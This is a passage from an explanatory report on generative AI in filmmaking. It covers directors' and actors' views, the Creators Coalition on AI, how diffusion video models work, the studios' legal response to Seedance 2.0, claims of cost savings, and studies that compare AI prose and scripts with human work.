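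McNitt rules out AI actors. She said everyone on screen in her film is human and that she would like to see less of Tilly Norwood, the best-known synthetic performer. Her rule is simple and fairly easy to check, but it covers only the people audiences see, so a production could follow it and still use AI for every background.

### Images that a production could not otherwise get

Steven Soderbergh used AI-generated video alongside archival material in *John Lennon: The Last Interview*, a documentary about the interview Lennon gave to a radio crew on 8 December 1980, hours before his murder. There is plenty of audio of the conversation but no film. Woods cites the documentary as evidence that AI can serve a specific purpose within a project that a person directs, without replacing the filmmaker's judgment or inventing a story from nothing.

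Documentary audiences expect pictures to record something real, so they might give an invented image some of the trust they give a photograph beside it. Kwan objects more generally that companies sell this technology as a tool for the imagination while other people use it for deepfakes. Soderbergh's defenders can answer that documentaries have long used re-enactments and animation, and that nobody mistakes a cartoon for evidence. That answer works as long as viewers can tell which images are invented, so a dreamlike sequence would be less likely to mislead them than a realistic shot of Lennon in a chair.

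Soderbergh has also praised AI in connection with his next film, about the Spanish-American War. The argument there is different because directors have filmed battles with actors, horses and ships for more than a century, so such images are out of reach only if the production can't pay for them. AI may allow a film that nobody would otherwise have financed, or it may let a studio avoid hiring extras and set builders it could have afforded.

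Harmony Korine's *Aggro Dr1ft* avoids the problem to some extent, because Korine wanted a strange look, not a cheap copy of a normal one. He combined thermal images with visual effects and AI, and told the *Los Angeles Times* that AI was "just another layer". Woods, who tells the story, admires Korine and has made four films with him. Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke, by contrast, went to an AI film festival expecting slop, or careless AI-made material. *AI didn't ruin these films. It made them possible* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes her surprise at the humanity of what she saw.

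The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, a critic of the AI companies, makes one of the best arguments that AI can give more people access to filmmaking. In HitRecord's *The AI debate is fracturing the creator community*, a conversation with Kwan from January 2026, he imagines two young people with no money and no way into Hollywood who use AI to make something that looks as expensive as *The Avengers*, and says he is "a hundred percent rooting" for them. He also admits that Hollywood is cliquish and has produced "a bunch of crap".

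Kwan replies that everyone can have access to a tool without sharing in the profits. He compares AI with Uber, which offered passengers cheap rides and then raised its prices, while drivers worked without the protections that taxi drivers had won. Gordon-Levitt adds that one of his own drivers received $30 of a $90 fare. An AI company and a video platform might likewise keep most of what the two newcomers' blockbuster earns. Gordon-Levitt concedes that the old taxi trade was exclusive and sometimes corrupt, and he isn't certain that the world was better before Uber. The comparison is about who sets the terms, and it doesn't give the newcomers a reason to avoid AI.

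### Leaving the decision to audiences

Howard mainly argued that filmmakers cannot settle the matter among themselves. Some people will choose AI methods and others traditional ones, and "audiences are ultimately going to tell us" which films are worth their time. Viewers already accept animated and computer-generated characters, he said, so they might accept synthetic ones. But he thought they would always want to connect with living actors, and he expected "room for all of it".

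He said this in New York at a festival for films made with AI, hosted by Runway, which makes video models. *Runway’s AI Festival Comes of Age With Ron Howard* (Unger, 2026) describes how the festival has grown since 2022 from a display of machine learning into a celebration of storytelling. Runway's co-chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, likewise told reporters that people are free to choose their medium. That is true of directors of Howard's standing, but a compositor whose employer switches to AI has much less choice.

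One objection comes from Lucas, who dislikes focus groups because "the audience doesn't know what they want to see" and thinks studios go wrong when they let viewers make the film. Howard means ticket sales rather than test screenings, but ticket sales only show a studio that people enjoyed a film, not whether they would have approved of how it was made. Most viewers have no idea how many artists a studio hired, and they could judge that only if studios told them.

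Gordon-Levitt separates great art from content that "moves numbers", meaning views and subscriptions. He leaves open whether AI will ever make great art, but has little doubt that it will beat people at moving numbers. If he is right, audiences could freely keep choosing AI-made work, and there would still be fewer jobs for people. Howard relies partly on the market, but he also said that he shared the creative community's concerns and that it was up to that community to work out legal and cultural guidelines.

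### Nolan and Snyder

Christopher Nolan hopes audiences will decide against AI. In July 2026 an interviewer compared AI to the Trojan Horse, and Nolan, who directed *The Odyssey*, replied, "Everyone knows the Greeks are inside it." He was pleased that people his children's age dismiss AI videos as slop, which he called "a very healthy skepticism". Dunn (2026), in *Nolan and Lucas Have VERY Different Stances About AI in Movies*, puts these remarks under a heading describing him as completely rejecting AI in films. But in the remarks Nolan praises suspicion of AI, which is milder than rejecting it, and the account of Howard's talk groups him with Spielberg among directors who would accept AI as a limited tool.

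Nolan's scepticism fits his working habits. He prefers film stock and practical effects, and he shot *The Odyssey* entirely on IMAX cameras. The Directors Guild of America elected him president in 2025, so he also has a professional duty to look out for directors' jobs.

Zack Snyder is closer to the supporters. In September 2026 he told the *Happy Sad Confused* podcast that he has ChatGPT on his phone and that he becomes concerned "once the humans are AI". "I think the humans need to be human," he said. *Zack Snyder Weighs in on AI in Film* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that he was less strict about visual effects, which he called "a slippery slope". This is nearly McNitt's rule, and it leaves Snyder free to use AI for effects, the part of filmmaking his own films rely on most. He expects the matter to get "muddy", and he is surely right, because effects artists already alter actors' faces and build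 digital doubles for stunts. Someone will have to decide how much of an actor can be artificial.

### Taking the artist's place

Travis Knight, who runs the stop-motion studio Laika, told Variety that he was not embracing AI "at all". He does not object to machines. *Travis Knight refuses to embrace AI in film 'at all'* reproduces his remarks that a pencil and a 3D printer are both technology. He thinks technology is useful when artists use it to amplify their voice. He worries that generative AI can supplant the artist, and he said a computer "cannot speak about humanity" when it doesn't know what humanity feels like.

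Woods would accept almost all of this. He too believes that a computer lacks the instincts and experience that make a story worth telling, and he concludes that filmmakers can safely use AI because they will still be needed. Knight draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. They disagree about whether AI, once studios adopt it, will remain a tool for artists or replace them.

The distinction is harder to draw than Knight suggests, because Laika prints puppet faces that sculptors could have made by hand. He could fairly answer that an artist designs each face and the printer only carries out the design, whereas an image generator supplies part of the design. That difference is real, and it supports his position better than the computer's lack of feeling does, since the printer has no feelings either. Knight also has a commercial interest in the public's taste for human work, because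 Laika's films appeal to audiences partly because they know people moved the puppets by hand.

After ByteDance released its video model Seedance 2.0 in China in February 2026, Rhett Reese, screenwriter of the *Deadpool* films, wrote, "I hate to say it. It's likely over for us," as Fortune (2026) reports. Kwan argues that AI can do great harm to the industry even if its work is mediocre. He points to McDonald's, which changed how a whole country eats without anyone thinking it served the best food. Generative AI need not compete with *Oppenheimer*, he says, if it is free, easy to get and good enough. Reese could therefore be right about jobs even if Knight is right about art.

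### Blending what people have already made

James Cameron objects that generative AI recycles what people have already made and lived through. *Quote of the day by filmmaker James Cameron on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him describing it as "all of human art and human experience put into a blender". Paul Feig, the director of *Bridesmaids*, made a similar argument at the Nantucket Film Festival in June. *Hollywood director Paul Feig* reports him saying that all AI can do is take what people have done, mix it and turn it into something that only seems original. "It's our old ideas," he said. He argued that AI can only follow people, because they go on having new experiences until they die.

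However, a work can mix old material and still be original. Lucas says he pitched *Star Wars* as "a 1920–1930s soap opera set in space", with dogs flying spaceships, and few people hold the borrowing against him. Feig's point about time is stronger, because a model learns from a fixed collection of past work, while a writer can put this morning's argument with her sister into a script. But she can also describe that argument to an AI model and ask for help with the scene, and the new experience is still hers. Feig's point therefore counts heavily against a studio that films whatever script a model produces, and much less against a writer who uses a model for help.

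Leonardo DiCaprio's claim that AI-made work lacks humanity survives this reply better, since it does not depend on originality. It is also harder to turn into a rule, because people will disagree about which films have humanity in them. (They disagreed about this long before AI.)

Cameron's ties to the AI industry complicate his position. In September 2024 he joined the board of Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a huge number of images taken from the web. He has since said that effects-heavy films need to become much cheaper, and that AI should help artists finish shots faster instead of putting half of them out of work. These views are compatible with the blender remark if he wants AI to speed up visual effects but not to invent films. Still, he has helped to govern a company that makes the kind of tool he criticized.

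Feig has no such connection on record. He also gave a reason for disliking AI that is unrelated to originality. He called it a technology "literally none of us asked for", in which billionaires invest to cut their workforces and raise their profits. This objection would still apply if an AI model produced perfectly original work, and might even be stronger.

### Consent and the Creators Coalition on AI

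Gordon-Levitt thinks the term "artificial intelligence" hides where the work comes from. He says AI companies collect videos, books, songs and articles, convert them into small units of data called tokens, and calculate the statistical relationships between the tokens. The results can be impressive, but the model could not produce them without that human work. He therefore wants AI companies to get consent from the people whose work they use, pay them, tell them what is happening and let them set conditions. Someone might license a home video at a certain price but forbid its use in anything political.

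He and Kwan are among the 18 founders of the Creators Coalition on AI, which began work in mid-2025 and announced itself that December. The others include the actor Natasha Lyonne, the *CODA* director Sian Heder, the former Academy president Janet Yang and Tim Friedlander, who leads an association of voice actors, according to Movieguide's *Who’s Leading the Charge of Hollywood Stars Fighting Back on AI?*. More than 500 people had signed at the launch, and Gordon-Levitt spoke of "many thousands" a month later. PetaPixel's *Creators Coalition Will Face Down the Threat From Generative AI* (2026) lists four priorities:

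- transparency, consent and payment for the use of content and data
- protection of jobs, and plans for workers who have to change them
- safeguards against misuse and deepfakes
- preserving human authorship in creative work

The coalition does not want to ban AI. "This is not a full rejection of AI," the founders wrote in a statement quoted in downthetubes' *Creators Coalition on AI gathers steam*. Gordon-Levitt said in HitRecord's *Announcing the Creators' Coalition on AI* that the threat came from "unethical business practices" and that the technology itself was exciting. Kwan sees no need for 99% of AI's applications, but he believes bans drive a technology underground and that anyone who demanded one would be "laughed out of the rooms" where executives decide how to use it. Critics could say that a group that rules out a ban in advance gives up its strongest threat.

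So far the coalition has mostly brought people together. Its founders spent months talking to unions, studios and agencies, and got leaders from the directors', writers', actors' and crew unions into one room with the Teamsters and a producers' group. In January 2026 the coalition was still run by volunteers, was looking for money and an executive director, and had not yet written the ethical standard it wants the industry to adopt. Kwan also spoke then of plans for lawsuits and state laws. Sundance Collab's *Exploring AI with the Creators Coalition on AI (CCAI)* (2026) advertises the first of the coalition's planned quarterly updates, which Ted Tremper gave in June 2026.

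Some of the coalition's founders have a stake in the outcome. The petition *Copyright Protection Guardrails Against OpenAI and Google* lists Lyonne and the filmmaker Paul Trillo as signatories under Asteria Studios, an AI film company. Kwan says their company trains its models entirely on licensed material, which makes them slower and "maybe not as good". A law requiring consent would hurt Asteria's larger rivals much more than Asteria. Kwan answers that the coalition needs people who understand the technology, and that a company which pays for its data can show others how to do it. Both points are reasonable, but Asteria would still gain a commercial advantage from such a law.

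Kathleen Kennedy, who co-founded Amblin with Spielberg and later ran Lucasfilm, has assembled a separate group of Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley. The group met privately until August 2026, when it published a framework in favour of human-controlled AI, according to *Hollywood’s Secret AI Talks Go Public. Here’s the Plan* by Rushfield (2026), who took part in the talks. Kwan had complained in January that too many of Hollywood's conversations about AI were happening in private. In September, Gordon-Levitt criticised AI companies' conduct more harshly than he had at the launch, saying that they were operating in such a way that "the law should be shutting them down", according to Dodds (2026), in *Joseph Gordon-Levitt Calls on Government to Shut Down and Regulate AI Companies*.

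Kwan himself points out that requiring consent may not help everyone who works on a film. Studios own the copyright in most films, including most of his, so a company that licensed every film it trained on would usually pay the studio, and the cinematographer, costume designer and gaffer might get nothing. Gordon-Levitt answers that these people signed their contracts before anyone imagined such a use, and that new laws should give them a share.

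Even after paying people a fair share, a studio could still replace them with the licensed model. Kwan expects the copyright dispute to end in a deal because executives care about copyright, and he fears that everyone will then declare AI ethical and stop worrying about jobs. Disney's behaviour suggests that he may be right. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, demanded that OpenAI curb the use of copyrighted characters in its video generator Sora 2. PetaPixel notes that a couple of months later, Disney agreed to let Sora generate its characters as part of a deal that included a $1 billion investment.

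## What is AI used for in film and television production?

Studios mostly use AI to create parts of a film, such as the crowd behind the actors, and to repair or finish footage a crew has already shot. By late 2026, a video model could produce a convincing shot of up to half a minute, with sound, for as little as a few dollars. A few people have made whole films largely with AI. Most of the impressive figures for speed and cost come from companies that sell the tools or have invested in them.

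### From a prompt to a shot

Most current video models are diffusion models, which learn to make video by learning to remove noise from it. The developer starts with an enormous number of clips and gives each a caption, such as "a woman in a red coat crosses a wet street at night". Software compresses each clip into a much smaller grid of numbers, because working on every pixel of every frame would cost too much. It then mixes in random noise, a little for some clips and a great deal for others:

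noisy clip = *a* × original clip + *b* × random noise

As *b* increases, the clip goes from looking like television with bad reception to showing almost nothing of the original picture. The model receives the noisy clip, the caption and the noise level, and estimates the noise. The training software records the noise it added, so it can measure the error and adjust the model's internal numbers to reduce it. After a huge number of rounds, the model makes good estimates even for clips outside the collection. It also learns to link words to pictures, because the caption is the best clue to what a very noisy clip contains.

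To make a new shot, the model starts from pure noise. It estimates the noise, the software removes part of it, and the two steps repeat, often dozens of times. The early rounds set the composition and broad movement, and the later ones add details such as skin and fabric. The model works on all the frames of a shot together, which helps keep a walking figure moving in the same direction. A decoder then turns the resulting grid of numbers into pixels. Different starting noise produces a different shot, even with the same prompt.

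The prompt steers every round. Many systems strengthen its influence by making two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerating the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

Setting *w* above 1 makes the shot follow the prompt more closely, though very high values tend to make it look harsh.

Users can also guide the model with pictures and footage. A director can supply a still as the first frame and let the model generate what follows, or keep most of an existing shot and regenerate only a car in the background. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 accepts up to nine images, three video clips and three audio clips along with the text, according to the company's technical report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026). A user can combine a face from a photograph with a movement from a video.

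### Why control and consistency are hard

Joshua Davies of Artlist said at SXSW that a cinematographer wants to move the camera by three inches rather than describe the move in writing. According to *AI requires the creative*, Artlist's account of the panel, he also said that she may want to change a light and has no way to express this through AI. Both changes are easy in the 3D software that effects artists use, because the scene consists of objects at known positions, including the camera. A typical video model has no record of objects and their positions. It has learned what "tracking left" tends to look like from captions that rarely mention inches. Changing the prompt also means generating the shot again, which may change the actor's expression or the wallpaper along with the camera.

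AI video is hard to keep consistent between shots because each shot is usually generated separately. A scene might show the same woman from across the room, then in close-up, then from behind. The prompt "a woman of forty with short dark hair" describes millions of people, so the model may produce a different one each time. A reference photograph helps a lot, but it doesn't show the back of her coat, so the model will fill that in differently from shot to shot.

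Generating the whole scene at once would avoid some of this, but it takes a lot of computing. Many models compare every part of a clip with every other part, so doubling the length can roughly quadruple the computing needed for those comparisons. Developers often extend a clip in pieces instead, and continuity then depends on how much of the earlier footage the model receives. Google's Gemini Omni used to continue a clip from its final frame alone, according to gen-ai.news' *Google AI Releases Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash* (2026). If an actress had turned her back by that frame, the model had no image of her face to work from. Since August 2026 the model has used up to ten seconds of earlier footage.

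Ten seconds is still short compared with a film. At another SXSW panel, which No Film School hosted, Gregory Jensen of the consultancy Accenture described a character who holds a can of Coke and seven minutes later picks up a Pepsi. (Human crews make such mistakes too, which is why they employ script supervisors.)

### Seedance 2.0 and the studios' response

Seedance 2.0 made these problems look much smaller. On 11 February 2026, Ruairi Robinson posted a realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt on X and said it came from a two-line prompt. ForkLog reported 1.6 million views. Rhett Reese responded to the clip by writing that it was likely over for people like him.

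Seedance 2.0 generates sound and pictures together and can cut between several shots within one clip, producing something close to an edited scene. Clips last 4 to 15 seconds, with a maximum resolution of 720p, which is low for a cinema. On ByteDance's own benchmark, it scored 3.75 out of 5 for motion in clips generated from text, while its nearest rival, Kling 3.0, scored 3.10. More independent evidence comes from the Arena website, where people compare two clips without knowing which models made them. Seedance 2.0 led Google's Veo 3.1 there by 79 points in April. By the usual formula for such ratings, viewers would prefer Seedance about 61% of the time, a clear lead, though other companies' models were not far behind.

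ByteDance also rated the motion in about 98% of the benchmark clips as usable, meaning it scored at least 3. But at the No Film School panel in March, Lauren Oliver, co-founder of the AI company IncanterAI, spoke of going through a hundred terrible AI shots to find a good one. She was speaking loosely and about AI shots in general, but both could be right about the same model, because a clip can have natural movement and still not be the shot the director wanted.

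The company listed several weaknesses, including lip-sync errors when more than one person speaks and trouble keeping several characters consistent. The fight clip was a fairly easy test of consistency because it has only two characters, both among the most photographed men in the world. The model had probably been trained on many images of them, and an unknown actor would have been harder to keep consistent.

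The studios responded with legal letters. Disney's lawyers accused ByteDance of keeping a pirate library of characters from Marvel, *Star Wars* and other franchises, and called this a virtual "smash-and-grab". According to Reuters' *ByteDance pledges to prevent unauthorised IP use on AI video tool* (2026), ByteDance promised on 16 February to prevent the unauthorised use of intellectual property, but it gave no specifics. Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony also sent letters. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association sent its first cease-and-desist letter to a major AI company and asked for written details of the safeguards within a week, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

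The Motion Picture Association blamed ByteDance rather than careless users, arguing that the company had trained Seedance 2.0 on studio films without permission and released it without safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Hollywood's MPA calls Bytedance's Seedance 2.0 a machine built for "systemic infringement"* (2026). Warner Bros. added that AI companies tend to infringe first for publicity, then add safeguards after lawyers contact them. SAG-AFTRA said it stood with the studios, although it was negotiating against them that month. TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist* quotes the union's complaint that the model used its members' voices and faces without permission.

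These complaints were about characters, films and faces, and the studios continued to pursue AI. About two weeks after the association's letter, Netflix announced it was buying an AI company.

### Davies's limits, eight months later

In March Davies told AFP that existing models handled simple static shots reasonably well but did poorly with complex camera movements and consistency across takes. Asking for an elaborate shot would produce "something random", he said in remarks carried by RTÉ. He also said at the Artlist panel that the maximum length of coherent footage had risen from eight seconds to fifteen in a year. Chad Nelson, a creative specialist at OpenAI, proposed a Thanksgiving dinner as a harder test, with twelve people talking over one another, food going round and a dog under the table. He said AI video of such a scene "gets muddy almost instantly".

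The limit on clip length rose quickly. By November, standard clips ran for 15 to 30 seconds and users expected built-in sound, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Higgsfield, an AI video platform, had raised its limit from about a minute to more than ten, as gen-ai.news' *Higgsfield takes AI video from 1 minute to over 10* (2026) reports. But the limit is only how much video the service will produce, and a director might keep much less than the full ten minutes.

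The evidence on consistency is better. On 25 November the Chinese company Sand.ai released MAGI-2, which makes 30-second shots at 1080p and accepts up to 20 pictures, videos and sound recordings as references. It ranked first for turning images into video on the list kept by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (智东西) tried it before release, and its article *视频模型黑马杀到全球第一，30秒长镜头一次生成，价格打到Seedance 1/10* (2026) describes a shot of an astronaut who floats across a space station and video-calls his daughter. His suit and its badges, a baby photograph clipped beside the screen and a red sticker on the girl's forehead all stayed the same for the full 30 seconds, even as the framing changed several times.

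MAGI-2 also made a shot from one still image in which the camera follows a vintage car round corners and through traffic, so Davies's remark about elaborate shots is out of date for at least some of them. His point about three inches holds up better, because a camera move can be attractive without being the exact one the cinematographer had in mind, and rankings based on viewers' preferences don't measure that difference. The astronaut scene is also far easier than Nelson's dinner, since it has one person in the room and another on a screen. Davies expected AI to manage the dinner within three years.

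Prices have fallen as well. MAGI-2 costs half a yuan per second, or about two dollars for a 30-second shot. That is a tenth of the price of ByteDance's newer Seedance 2.5, according to 智东西. Google charges seven cents a second for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026). Even at Oliver's rate of one good shot in a hundred, a usable 15-second clip would cost about $105. Somebody would also have to watch 25 minutes of video to find it, and on a professional production that person's time could easily cost more than the clips.

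### From script to release

AI use is least documented in development, when writers draft the script and producers plan the budget. Oliver said she wanted AI to do her dishes so she could spend more time writing. The website No Film School recommends AI for organising lists of scenes and for budgeting, tasks that assistant directors and line producers normally do. Some writers surely use chatbots for drafts, but they have little reason to say so publicly.

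AI is more established in previsualisation, the rough moving images that help a director plan shots. Axios reports that Amazon MGM Studios uses it to map scenes before filming. Christina Lee Storm of Secret Level, a studio built around AI, described teams that see their film at near-final quality before filming starts. Storyboard and previsualisation artists usually make these images, so AI speeds up their work or takes over some of it. It may also reduce work later in the production, because crews needn't build sets for scenes the director has already dropped.

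Filmmakers have started using AI to generate the setting around actors during a shoot. In April 2026 the director Jon Erwin's company, Wonder Project, and the AI company Luma launched a venture called Innovative Dreams. It films actors without a green screen or motion-capture suits, then places them in an AI-generated world within minutes, according to eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026). The director can see roughly how the shot will look while the actors are still there to do another take.

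Erwin says this preserves the core of filmmaking, which he defines as the relationship between the actor, the director and the camera. The process reduces the work of people who build sets, dress locations and combine images for effects, and his definition leaves them out. Matt Damon starred in *The Odyssey*, which Christopher Nolan shot on three continents, and doubts that studios will pay for films like it for much longer.

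AI has produced its most visible results in visual effects. Netflix names three productions in its *Q2 26 Shareholder Letter* (2026): *Glory* from India, *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri* from Brazil and the American documentary series *The American Experiment*. Their makers used generative AI to create larger crowds, historical battles and wide shots that establish a place. Extras, digital artists and matte painters (who create backgrounds) would otherwise have done much of that work. But Netflix says that some productions would have had to leave out key shots without AI, and in those cases it did not replace anyone.

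Filmmakers use AI to clean up footage and sound. It can remove cars and power lines from a shot, which could take an effects company weeks of tracing by hand, and recover dialogue recorded on a noisy beach or in a jungle. It speeds up the work of rotoscope artists and sound editors, and on a small film it may do work that the production couldn't afford to hire anyone for.

InterPositive, which Netflix bought from Ben Affleck, makes tools for this stage. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck says his team filmed its own training material on a soundstage and built models for problems such as missing shots, wrong lighting and backgrounds that need replacing. TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck's AI Production Startup* reports that a production then trains a model on its dailies, the footage it shoots each day. This should make the results more consistent, since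 the model can learn what the set and the actors look like from many angles and has less to invent. The method suits repairs better than new scenes because the production has to film the dailies first.

AI dubbing tools translate dialogue and generate it in a voice like the original actor's. No Film School recommends one such tool as an alternative to expensive, low-quality dubbing companies. These tools could take work from dubbing actors and the people who direct them. Lip-sync software changes the actor's mouth movements to match the new words. The Swedish science fiction film *Watch the Skies* used it for its 2025 release in American cinemas. The original cast recorded the English dialogue themselves, so English-speaking dubbing actors still lost a possible job.

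In marketing, Netflix uses AI to adapt promotional material into many languages, according to ETCentric's *Netflix Highlights Tech and Innovation in Q3 Earnings Report*. Amazon's Prime Video uses AI to write shorter plot summaries. Translators, designers and copywriters do these jobs. Few of them appear in a film's credits, which may be why they seldom come up in Hollywood's argument about AI.

### How much does it save?

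Netflix says that, as of July, its creative partners had used generative AI on roughly 300 titles in 2026, mostly in post-production. The figure shows that AI is now common at Netflix, but not how much of it viewers see, because a series in which AI removed one lamp post may count the same as one in which it generated a battle scene.

Netflix's best-known claim of savings from AI concerns *The American Experiment*. Co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said that the documentary's 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage took half the usual time and half the usual cost, according to *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026). Viewers can judge the quality of the footage, but they have only Sarandos's word for the savings, because he gave no dollar amounts and there is no traditionally made version to compare. If the makers would otherwise have left out the battles, as Netflix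 suggests some productions would, then using AI added to their spending instead of reducing it.

Netflix expects to spend savings on more programmes, so they may never reduce its overall budget. It spent $17.1 billion on content in 2025 and could spend up to $20 billion in 2026.

Netflix paid $587 million for InterPositive in March, or more than $29 million for each of its fewer than 20 employees. The price suggests that Netflix expects large savings or better programmes, or at least wanted to keep the technology from its rivals. In July Sarandos still described the results as "early days". The public got a possible example of them in October with *Animals*, which Affleck directed for Netflix. He said he had used AI "for lots of things" in it but would not say which, and compared himself to a magician protecting his tricks, according to The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI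 use in new film Animals*. His reluctance makes some sense, since good effects work is often invisible, but it means that nobody outside the production can tell what the technology contributed.

In March, Albert Cheng of Amazon MGM made the boldest claim, that AI could allow five films to be made for the price of one. He also told Axios that crews could see near-final visuals on the day of the shoot and that the time savings shortened the wait between seasons. Same-day visuals are plausible, since Erwin describes something similar, but Cheng did not identify five such films or give budgets to support the cost claim.

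Cheng's ratio of five films for the price of one means cutting the cost of each film by 80%. If visual effects took up a third of a film's budget, which is a large share, and AI made them free, the studio could afford three films for the price of two. To reach five for the price of one, it would also have to cut deeply into sets, locations, equipment and crew, or make smaller films. Some of the actors and directors Cheng has promised to keep, partly for copyright reasons, are very expensive, so the savings would have to come disproportionately from everyone else.

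Artlist's evidence is a commercial for the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season, which it made in February in under five days with its own tools. The speed is impressive. AFP also reported that the commercial cost a fraction of the millions usually associated with such advertising, but those millions normally include airtime, which costs the same however a company makes its commercial. A company advertising its own AI tools can also choose shots that the tools do well, whereas a film crew has to shoot what is in the script. Davies said the aim was to show creative people getting the best out of the tool, and the commercial is reasonable evidence of that. He expected AI to reduce the cost of films significantly without eliminating it, which is much more cautious than Cheng's estimate.

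### Films made largely with AI

*Young Washington*, which stars William Franklyn-Miller and Ben Kingsley, is the first feature film to use Innovative Dreams' process. By late July 2026 it had taken more than $40 million at the box office, twice its production budget, according to eNCA. That implies a budget of about $20 million, which is low for a historical film with an Oscar winner in the cast. Cinemas usually keep around half of ticket sales, so by then the film had roughly earned back its production budget, not counting marketing. That is a respectable commercial result and good evidence that people will pay to see actors in AI-generated settings. Whether the film was made "largely with AI" depends on what one counts, because a model generated much of the scenery but people gave the performances.

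*Love You*, a 95-minute film in the Indian language Kannada, went much further in 2025. The director S. Narasimhamurthy and one AI specialist made its pictures, voices and music with AI tools for about a million rupees, or roughly $12,000. The models they used were much worse than those of November 2026, and the film is better known for how it was made than for its story.

*Critterz*, an animated feature that grew out of a short Nelson made with OpenAI's image generator, is a more conventional production. In 2025 its producers said they planned to use human writers and voice actors, with a budget of under $30 million. They hoped to finish in about nine months, while animated features often take three years. Nelson, who works for OpenAI, said at SXSW that a good story "will still take a team" and that settling the script took six months, by far the longest part of the process. A faster video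 model would not have shortened that stage much.

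## Is AI-made work as good as human work, and do audiences care?

In blind tests, general readers often prefer short passages of AI prose to those by trained writers, but scripts by people still do better than AI scripts. Readers who believe a machine wrote a story tend to rate it a little lower, though they don't necessarily spend less on it. Most of the evidence comes from texts that take a few minutes to read, and writing a film or television series is much harder.

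### Trained writers against AI models

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI imitations of famous authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. Twenty-eight writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions for writing excerpts of up to 450 words. The instructions included 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the excerpt.

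Readers then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt side by side, without labels, and chose the better one. The 28 writers served as expert readers but never judged their own work. The researchers also recruited 516 college-educated readers online.

In a further round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they gave it extra training, on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They report the results as odds ratios, which compare the odds that readers choose the AI excerpt with the odds that they choose the human one. Because one of the two must win, this ratio is the square of the ordinary odds:

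odds ratio = (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))²

Here *p* is the share of comparisons that the AI excerpt won. The expert readers' odds ratio of 1.87 for the quality of fine-tuned AI writing sounds like a preference of nearly two to one, but it means that the AI won 58% of the time. The other ratios convert in the same way:

| Readers | Question | Prompted AI won | Fine-tuned AI won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
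| Trained writers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |

(In their report on the same experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, give stronger expert preferences: 82.7% for people over prompted AI, and 62% for AI after fine-tuning. Three experts judged each pair, and counting each pair by majority vote would produce roughly those figures.)

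Fine-tuning therefore reversed the experts' verdict, while general readers thought the AI wrote better even before it. But general readers hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted excerpts. Their agreement was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the experts, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. General readers often praised a passage for being easy to follow, while the experts wrote about narrative voice and the characters' inner lives.

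A studio might care more about the general readers, since they resemble its customers. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a similar blind quiz in The New York Times, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. That is a small majority among people who chose to take the quiz, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most readers notice something missing from AI prose.

### Why prompting and fine-tuning gave opposite results

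Prompting doesn't change the model itself, so a prompted model can pick up an author's subjects and some of the author's phrasing, but it keeps habits from its general training, such as clichés and unnecessary explanation. The novelist Vauhini Vara, whom Chakrabarty and colleagues quote, described ChatGPT's voice as "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat". Trained writers noticed these habits and disliked them. They were less likely to choose a prompted excerpt the more confident a detection program was that a machine had written it. General readers minded the habits much less.

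Fine-tuning adjusts the model's internal numbers. The researchers bought each author's e-books, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. They then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's prose. This gave each copy many examples of the contest task, which was to write a given set of events as that author would. The researchers kept the contest passages out of the training material and checked that the AI excerpts did not repeat the books word for word.

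The extra training removed most traces of machine writing. The detection program Pangram identified 97% of the prompted excerpts as AI but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, clichés accounted for only about 16% of the link between detectability and the experts' dislike, and the rest is harder to explain. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it. The number of books an author had written made little difference, so a short list of credits offers a writer little protection.

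The contest was not entirely fair to the human writers. The models were fine-tuned on everything the author had published, while the writers had 20 passages and whatever they had already read. The writers were also imitating somebody else, which most novelists don't train to do. The experiment shows that AI can beat good young writers at imitation, but not that it can beat the stories they would write in their own voices. Imitation still matters in a television writers' room, where staff writers work with somebody else's characters.

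### Scripts

Scripts need different skills from prose because a camera can't film a character's thoughts. In *Beyond Direct Generation*, Lei, Zong and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 professional screenwriters of Chinese television drama to score versions of 32 scenes from four series. The screenwriters didn't know who or what had written each version. They used a 12-point scale, on which 6 or 7 means acceptable, 8 good, and 9 or 10 excellent.

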